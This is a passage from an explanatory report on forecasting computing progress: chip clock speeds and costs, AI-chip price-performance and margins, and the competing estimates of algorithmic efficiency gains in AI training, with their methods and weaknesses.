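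With a fixed voltage, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power use by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice as much power and gets hotter. Designers responded by holding the clock frequency down and using the extra transistors for more cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to around 2006.

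### Clock-speed forecasts and the outcome

The 2001 roadmap forecast that the fastest clock speed on a chip would rise from 1.7 gigahertz (billion steps per second) that year to 28.8 gigahertz in 2016. Instead, clock speeds levelled off at around 3 to 4 gigahertz, according to *Dennard Scaling Ended and Everything Changed*, a page of technical notes.

| Year | 2001 forecast (GHz) | Forecast ÷ outcome of 3–4 GHz |
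|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 2.9–3.8 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 4.8–6.4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 7.2–9.6 |

The 2016 error is at least 2.0 log units out of a predicted increase of 2.8, so most of the predicted progress never happened. The comparison is slightly unfair because the roadmap predicted the speed of the fastest local clock, which could exceed the speed of signals travelling across the whole chip.

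The forecast was more modest than those in earlier editions. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online investigation comparing the roadmaps, reports that until 2000 they modelled clock speeds as doubling with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of 1.4, and splitting the chip's work into shorter steps supplied another 1.4. The 2001 edition noted that the steps could not keep getting shorter. The roadmap did not add the limit on power to its reasons for slower growth until 2007, when it cut the long-run rate from 17 to about 8 percent a year. At 8 percent a year, that edition's starting speed of 4.7 gigahertz in 2007 would reach about 9.4 in 2016, so even the corrected forecast was more than twice the actual speed.

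Engineers had known about the physical problem for decades. Dennard warned in a 1974 paper that leakage would not scale with everything else, and in a 1995 paper he and two colleagues expected it to remain fairly unproblematic until 2004, which was about right. Nobody could forecast whether someone would find a way around it. In 2007, after roughly a decade of research across the industry, Intel introduced a replacement for the leaky insulating layer, but no comparable fix restored the fall in voltage. Asked during the investigation whether the roadmaps had been wishful thinking, Dennard replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

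The roadmaps also stated that their figures were targets, some of which nobody yet knew how to meet. This partly excuses the engineers, but other people used the numbers as forecasts or even as data. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, whose source note lists measured speeds for 1976 to 1999 and the roadmap's projections for 2001 to 2016.

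### Changes in the long-run rate

The cost of computing is a broader measure than clock speed because it also reflects more transistors, better designs and cheaper manufacturing, but how fast it falls has still changed a great deal. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, to estimate a separate trend for each decade after 1945. Costs had barely fallen before 1945. Coyle and Hampton extended this approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Here are both sets of results in natural logarithms.

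| Period | What the cost covers | Rate of decline (log units per year) | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 0.45 | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 0.43 | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 0.36 | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 0.22 | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.74 | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 0.61 | 440-fold |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 0.45 | 89-fold |
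| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 0.21 | 8-fold |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 0.03 | 1.4-fold |

Extrapolating the 1975–1985 trend for another ten years would have predicted a 9-fold gain, which was too low by a factor of nearly 200 (5.3 log units). With the volatility typical of a technology improving at that rate, Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a standard deviation of only about 1.1 log units. Either the underlying rate of progress changed or the measurements exaggerate the break.

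There is some reason to suspect the measurements, because Nordhaus had to link different tests together, and the programs he used to rate newer computers date from 1984 onwards, almost exactly when the trend accelerates. Such tests can disagree even over short periods. On two tests of the same 30 machines from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 0.24 and 0.38 log units a year. But when Nordhaus checked the linked index by timing simple arithmetic on a modern computer, the machine was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The index was therefore roughly right over the whole period, though it could still assign progress to the wrong decades.

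The 2011 paper by Nagy and colleagues tested whether progress had been exponential. It used record-breaking values for data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each measured in absolute terms and per dollar, which gave six series. Most of them began in the nineteenth century. In all six, an accelerating rate of improvement fitted significantly better than a constant one.

One curve they tried has a doubling time that shrinks by a fixed amount each year:

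performance = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *t* is time, *α* and *β* set the level and pace, and *λ* determines the shape. When *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When *λ* is negative, the doubling time shrinks by |*λ*| × ln 2 years every year. A value of −0.1, for example, would shorten it by about eight months per decade. The doubling time would then reach zero on a specific date, when performance would be infinite. That is physically impossible, so the curve would have to fail before then. Two straight-line trends joined at a break fitted about as well, and so did a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. There was not enough data to tell which was best, although their extrapolations differ enormously.

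Nagy and colleagues cautioned that curves fitted to past data may not predict the future. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, just as clock speeds were stalling. Coyle and Hampton's results for the following years show progress slowing, so extrapolating the acceleration would have given a worse forecast than assuming a constant rate.

The slowdown was uneven. Coyle and Hampton measured both how quickly a computer completes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Single-task speed improved more slowly from about 2005, but the number of tasks completed, which benefits from additional cores, grew at about its earlier pace until around 2015. After 2015, CPU costs were nearly flat on average across four tests. They fell on three, though one of those declines was not statistically significant, and rose on the fourth. Pandemic shortages may have contributed,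 but the slowdown began earlier.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

Work that computers can split into many parallel calculations, including most AI, moved to graphics processing units (GPUs). Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation on GPUs fell by 0.33 log units a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 0.19 from 2015 to 2022. The overall trend therefore depends on how much computing runs on each kind of chip. If GPUs did 1 percent of all computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10 percent a year, the combined cost fell by only 0.04 log units a year after 2015. If their share grew by 30 percent a year, the combined cost fell by 0.19.

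Someone who always buys the best-value GPU would also see a different rate of progress from someone who buys an average one. Ponce, in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, used Epoch AI's data to plot the GPU with the best price-performance at each date. That price-performance rose from about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, or about 39 percent a year, and improved fastest after 2017. Coyle and Hampton instead fitted a trend to all 470 GPUs in an earlier version of the data and found a slowdown after 2015.

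For chips designed for AI, the latest measured trend is Epoch AI's estimate that cost-effectiveness improved by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300, which appears in the sales data from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also an improvement of about 49 percent a year. The agreement is encouraging, but the longer comparison involves only two chips.

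Performance per dollar improved little within a single product. The H100's rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, through price cuts and inflation. Most of the overall gain came when buyers switched to newer chips, so forecasting next year's performance per dollar requires knowing when the next generation will ship in volume, which a smooth trend doesn't show.

### Shorter numbers

Shorter numbers alone contribute nothing to the 49 percent annual growth, because Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits. Raw operations per dollar would show faster progress. If buyers had switched completely from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over three years, the raw count would have grown by 1.49 × 1.26 = 1.88 times a year, with shorter numbers accounting for more than a third of the growth in log units. Whether that gain counts as hardware progress is debatable, because it is useful only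 if researchers find training methods that tolerate the rounding errors.

Operations per second also leave out some improvements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's chips could do 4.6 times as much work running AI agents as a year earlier, although their capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of that capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Memory speed, software and the connections between chips all affect how much of a chip's peak speed a user can use, so real performance can improve faster or more slowly than the specifications suggest.

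### Production cost and the buyer's price

Wright's law and the general Moore's law are usually models of cost, but AI developers pay a price that includes the seller's profit. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) covers the quarterly results Nvidia published on November 17, 2026, which showed revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. If Nvidia had charged just enough to break even, its prices would have been about 2.3 times lower with no improvement in technology. That equals about two years of progress at 49 percent a year. The figure is approximate because net income also reflects taxes and investment gains.

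A change in profit margins can therefore hide technical progress or look like it. If competition forced margins down, price-performance would improve faster than the chips did. If demand exceeded supply, sellers could keep most of the benefit of a better chip, and buyers would see little improvement. Forecasting the price an AI developer will pay requires forecasting competition and demand as well as manufacturing.

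Epoch AI's trend values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Removing 56 percent of the GB300's price reduces that ratio to about 1.1, so Nvidia's profit may account for most of the difference. If Google's share of spending grew, Epoch AI's average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip got better or cheaper to make. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and if Epoch AI valued those sales at the market price, they would lower the average.

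The price data cover only the AI chip or module, not the rest of the server. Epoch AI also uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100, so later discounts and shortages do not appear in the trend. A developer's actual costs could therefore be more erratic than the published figures.

### Which measures stayed predictable

Transistor density was the most regular of these measures because it depends directly on the spacing of printed lines. The industry still misjudged the pace in 1994, and from about 2008 processor density no longer fully doubled with every node. But density kept rising after Dennard scaling ended, while clock speed, which also needed the voltage to fall, did not. A forecaster extending past trends in 2001 would have had about the same evidence for both.

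The direction of computing costs was predictable over most ten-year periods, but the rate of change was not. Even among the post-war decades before 2000, the rate varied more than threefold, and for CPUs it later fell almost to zero. A forecaster in 2005 who chose CPUs as the measure of computing would have missed the continued improvement in GPUs. For AI chips, Epoch AI's sales-weighted series covers only 12 quarters and one major change of generation, which is enough to estimate a recent rate but not how often that rate changes.

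## How the rate of algorithmic progress in AI is measured

Anyone can calculate a chip's price-performance from its price and rated speed, but researchers have to infer the efficiency of a training method from records of which AI systems reached which level of performance, when, and with how much compute. Many of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses. The main estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because the data are sparse and their assumptions are hard to check.

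### Compute needed to reach a fixed threshold

The simplest approach is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it at each date. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made their AlexNet estimate this way in 2020. Using mostly public code, they trained image-recognition networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found that the least compute needed halved every 16 months. For a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, the halving time was 17 months.

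Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they did not have to guess how much compute others had used. But they had few data points, and the other tasks they studied improved at very different rates. English-to-French translation needed 61 times less compute after three years, or 3.9 times less each year. In the board game Go, a new program matched its predecessor after one year with an eighth of the compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI surpassed its own system after three months with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 625-fold reduction over a year if that pace continued.

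Hernandez and Brown described a pattern that may explain some of these differences. A new capability typically takes a great deal of compute at first, and then engineers refine it so that it takes much less. A measurement that starts just after a breakthrough includes this rapid reduction but leaves out the breakthrough itself. If no system could achieve the result the year before, there is no earlier compute figure to compare with.

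The choice of threshold matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet:

| Accuracy to match | Halving time (months) | Implied fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

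The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how hard the chosen threshold is. An old method can reach an easy threshold with more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. The same method may miss a hard threshold at almost any compute budget, so nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic. The threshold in the last row is close to the best accuracy of the time, and the resulting rate is implausibly high.

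At AlexNet's own accuracy of about 63 percent, the table implies a halving time of less than eight months. That is half of what OpenAI found, so the threshold cannot be the only reason the two studies disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest another reason, that an old network retrained today benefits from modern software libraries, which shrinks the gap between old and new methods.

The measured rate of progress can also depend on the choice of benchmark or metric. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted that language models' errors in predicting text had fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text they could handle had followed a different trend.

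### Scaling laws with a time term

Researchers can avoid picking a threshold by fitting one equation to data from many models. They start with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. They then add the date as an input and calculate how much extra compute would have improved performance as much as one year of algorithmic progress did.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated algorithmic progress in image recognition by fitting an equation to a dataset that extended an earlier collection of 124 models. In their equation, each additional year raised a model's effective compute score by 0.159, and each additional natural-log unit of actual compute raised it by 0.154. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, natural-log units of compute, a factor of 2.8. When they refitted the equation to resampled data, the average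 halving time for required compute was 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 months. This interval corresponds to yearly progress of between 1.4-fold and 10-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, with their scores on three standard sets of English text. The score was the loss, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to the word that actually comes next. They began with a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022:

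*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data. The exponents *α* and *β* determine how quickly those losses shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

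To represent algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year, at constant rates *a* and *b*. After *t* years, a model with *N* parameters performs like an older one with *N* × *e*^(*at*), and *D* tokens do the work of *D* × *e*^(*bt*). The augmented scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N* *e*^(*at*))^*α* + *B*/(*D* *e*^(*bt*))^*β*

Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two rates, *a* and *b*, add together, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(*a* + *b*) years.

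The fitting procedure does not estimate *a* and *b* directly. It estimates how fast each loss term falls per year when size and data stay the same, which is *aα* for parameters and *bβ* for data, and then divides by the exponents:

1. For parameters, the yearly effect is 0.004 and *α* is 0.068, so *a* is about 0.06.
2. For data, the yearly effect is 0.036 and *β* is 0.040, so *b* is 0.90.
3. The sum is 0.96 log units a year, or a factor of 2.6.
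4. The halving time is 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues resampled their data and report a median estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They could not show separately that parameters or tokens had become more useful, since neither yearly effect differed significantly from zero. Resampled datasets that gave a high value for one effect tended to give a low value for the other, so the total was better determined than either effect alone.

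The total still depends on a ratio of two small numbers. The 95 percent interval for *β* runs from 0.023 to 0.062. If *β* were 0.06 and the yearly effect stayed the same, *b* would fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and the halving time would rise to 12.6 months.

Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91 percent of the variation, but several others did almost as well, including some whose exponents changed over time. Pooling the ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

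For the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues updated the data and obtained 6.1 months from the preferred equation and 7.5 months from all versions of the equation pooled. They summarised the result as about 8 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22. They described this as a 90 percent interval in the abstract and a 95 percent interval in the main text. As a yearly rate, the central estimate is close to 3-fold, and the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

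The threefold figure became standard, although it describes a period that ended in 2023 and is based on the assumption that the rate was constant. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change at the start of a chosen year, progress looked somewhat faster afterwards whichever year they picked, but only a break at 2017 made a large difference. They had too little data to rule out smaller changes. Their constant rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

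### Differences between laboratories

Under the augmented scaling law, every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Anthropic could not then have better algorithms than xAI in 2025, nor could xAI have better ones than a university. Such differences are probably related to how much compute and data each laboratory uses, because laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train. If they were unrelated, the differences would only add noise.

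The direction of the bias depends on whether laboratories with better methods use more data or less. If they use more, their models have low losses for both reasons, but the equation accounts only for the data. It therefore attributes too much of the improvement to data, and the estimate of *β* is too high. Since *b* is the yearly effect divided by *β*, the estimate of progress is then too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, because they can beat their rivals with a modest dataset while weaker laboratories compensate with huge ones, more data seems to help very little. The estimate of *β* is then too low, and progress looks too fast.

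Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The method estimated 16.5 percent when data and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence for the second case. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the amount of data have found a *β* of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. With *β* at 0.37 and the same yearly effect, *b* would be 0.10 instead of 0.90. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the 2024 study may have overstated the logarithmic rate of progress by a factor of about nine. If so, the compute needed for a given result would halve every 76 months instead of every 8.4, and algorithms would have progressed far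 more slowly than AI chips, with efficiency improving by only about 12 percent a year.

Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but a full ninefold correction still seems too large, because Whitfill warns that the two values of *β* could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already discussed one of them. About 80 percent of their models with known compute fall in a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes, so they could not use the data to tell a small exponent from a large one.

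A cruder check in the 2024 study also points to faster progress. Ho and colleagues looked at models whose losses were close to those of three well-known systems, and measured how quickly the compute used to train them fell. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. This calculation does not use *β*, so an error in *β* cannot affect it. It uses few models, and laboratories still chose which ones to train, but even the slowest of the three rates is 1.7-fold a year. OpenAI's AlexNet experiments, in which the researchers controlled the training, also gave 1.7-fold a year.

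Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting the quality of its methods.

### A common scale for capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models that share the same methods. It also uses scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills instead of the loss on old text collections.

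Such tests don't last long. A weak model scores near zero and a strong one near 100 percent, so a single test can track progress for only a year or two. The researchers therefore placed tests and models on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*:

expected score = *σ*(*s*(*C* − *D*))

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting is at 2.65.

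They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *q*

*k* is how much capability rises with each log unit of compute, and *q* is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* is based on Meta's Llama models, which come in families whose members differ in size but are trained in the same way. Three families of four models gave an average *k* of 0.168. With that value, going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's without any change in *q* would take about 500 times as much compute.

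Next they subtracted *k* ln *F* from each model's capability to obtain *q*. Among the most capable models at each date, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

Since *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes to it have large effects on the estimated rate of progress. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the confidence intervals extend from 1-fold, which is no progress, to 50-fold. Using models from one family removes much of the confounding between compute and methods, but the result then depends on twelve models from a single company.

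The same study produced several other estimates. Tracking the models with the highest *q* at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9-fold a year (range 3 to 40). According to Epoch AI's summary, an ordinary regression gave 20-fold, and directly tracking the compute of models with similar capability gave about 10-fold (individual results from 2 to 400). The summary lists another 2025 estimate, by Whitfill and two co-authors, of 3-fold a year (interval 2 to 40).

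Developers can train models to do well on popular tests without making them equally better at other work, which weakens all the estimates on this scale. Ho guesses that this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

### Lines through the most efficient models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the fastest widely cited estimate, using one of the simplest methods. Scher used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks, with data from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of several scores on the index, Scher found the models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. A line fitted to those models on a logarithmic scale shows how fast the required compute fell.

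The median rate of decline among the lines was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores Scher considered most informative was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. The lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and none passed through more than eight models. Scher's overall judgement, which also drew on other studies, was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

One objection is that some lines start with unusually inefficient models. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the dataset to score at least 45, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. Scher agrees that nobody invented ten times better algorithms in that week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok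 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to an efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

Scher tested how much this matters by removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Inefficient starting points therefore explain some of the highest figures but not the general result. Missing data could still have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of how much compute it used.

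Errors in the compute figures cause a related problem, because the method selects the model that used the least compute at each date. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model is likely to end up on the line, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold because of a few wrong entries, which Scher then corrected.

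Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress that the trend lines might measure. Catch-up progress is the decline in the compute needed to match an existing capability, while frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because later developers know that the result is possible and can train their models on the outputs of earlier ones (distillation). It is the right quantity for forecasting how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, but it would exaggerate how quickly the best models will improve.

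Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training compute. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. But it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run.

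### Falling prices

Prices offer evidence that does not depend on knowing anyone's training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models through three tests, of scientific reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, so their figures include the long answers of reasoning models. Their regression was

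log price = *c*₀ + *c*₁ × logit(score) + *c*₂ × time

The logit function stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where small gains in score are harder to achieve. The coefficient *c*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a given score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price for a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

That fall reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better algorithms. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers repeated the regression with open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and offer them as a service, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in open-weight prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices, and estimated that better algorithms cut prices about 3-fold a year. For example,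 a 4.2-fold fall in open-weight prices and a 1.4-fold fall in hardware prices would give a factor of 3.

This figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training it. A developer can lower the price of an answer by training a small model for longer, which raises the training compute. The subtraction is also imperfect, because if providers of open-weight models cut their margins or kept their chips busier, the savings would count as algorithmic progress.

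The rate also varied with the quality of the models. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. For the software test, they had 21 price points, too few to rule out zero progress. When they included every model, instead of only those with the best combinations of price and score, the falls were smaller by a factor of almost two.

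*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists the price-based result alongside the 2024 study and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The halving times are 7½, 8 and 6 months respectively. Their closeness is only limited reassurance, because the first is for running models in 2024 and 2025, the second is for training them between 2012 and 2023, and the third is one person's guess.

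### Missing data on post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. Post-training turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, and it has become a large part of how developers improve their best systems. None of the estimates based on training compute covers post-training properly, because developers publish very little about how much compute it takes.

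The 2024 study excluded post-training altogether. Later studies include its benefits, because it raises benchmark scores, but mostly leave out the compute it uses. Suppose two models each used 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, and the newer one used another 10²⁵ in post-training. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the true gain is 5-fold, but a study that counts only pre-training compute will report a 10-fold gain.

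This error was probably small until recently. Scher believed that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models up to September 2025, with Grok 4 as an exception. The error matters more as post-training grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on expanding post-training for a smaller model.

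The few estimates for post-training alone are rough. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that individual techniques usually produced gains of 5-fold to 30-fold. In August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models had produced a gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests, comparable to the gain from the Transformer. These are one-time gains, so calculating a yearly rate would also require knowing how often developers find such techniques. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3-fold per year but gave no reasoning for it.

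### The range of estimates and Ho's best guess

| Study | What falls | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2020) | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute, predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
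| Scher (2025) | Training compute to catch up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (overall judgement) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Cost of running models, without hardware gains | 3-fold | Not given |

The central estimates for training compute rise down the table, but this is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because nobody has applied a single method to the whole period. The later studies switched from measuring how well models predict text to how well they answer test questions, began to include the benefits of post-training and, in Scher's case, measured catch-up.

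Policy documents cite quite different estimates from this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. That range matches the interval in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, before they widened it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. The difference matters for rules that apply above a fixed threshold of training compute. If training a dangerous model takes 100 times the threshold, progress at 3-fold a year would bring it below the threshold in about four years, and progress at 60-fold a year would do so in just over one.

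After reviewing most of these studies in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training, and Ho wrote that it might change from one day to the next. Ho believes that progress is at least several-fold a year mainly because different methods give rates at least that high. Comparisons between individual models also support this. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho finds 10-fold hard to explain by better algorithms alone, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design.

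## What the measured gains in efficiency consist of

The 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023 is also hard to explain by a steady stream of inventions, since few people could list improvements that multiply to anything near that figure. Researchers have looked for its sources by retraining models with old components and old data. Most individual inventions saved little compute. Two changes appear to save far more in large training runs than in small ones, and better data may have contributed more than better model designs.

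### LSTMs, Transformers and how to split a training budget

Until 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary at each token, so a detail from early in the text has to be retained through many updates. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can access every earlier token directly. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

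The other big change was in how developers divide their compute. Since training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, a fixed budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, their rule is

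parameters = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × *C*^0.73 and tokens = 4.6 × 10⁴ × *C*^0.27

where *C* is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but give it only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, and the rule took the name of their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models behind it and partly to parameters that the OpenAI team had left out of its count.

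For a run of 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text. DeepMind's equation puts the best split at about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, and a run that follows it needs 3.4 times less compute to match the Kaplan model's loss. The saving grows with the size of the run. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a factor of only 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2 at 10²⁰, so OpenAI's mistake in Kaplan's rule wasted little compute in small experiments. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the factor is about 18.

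### Removing improvements one at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve. The November 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives these results:

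| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU), which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
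| A newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | less than 1.05 |

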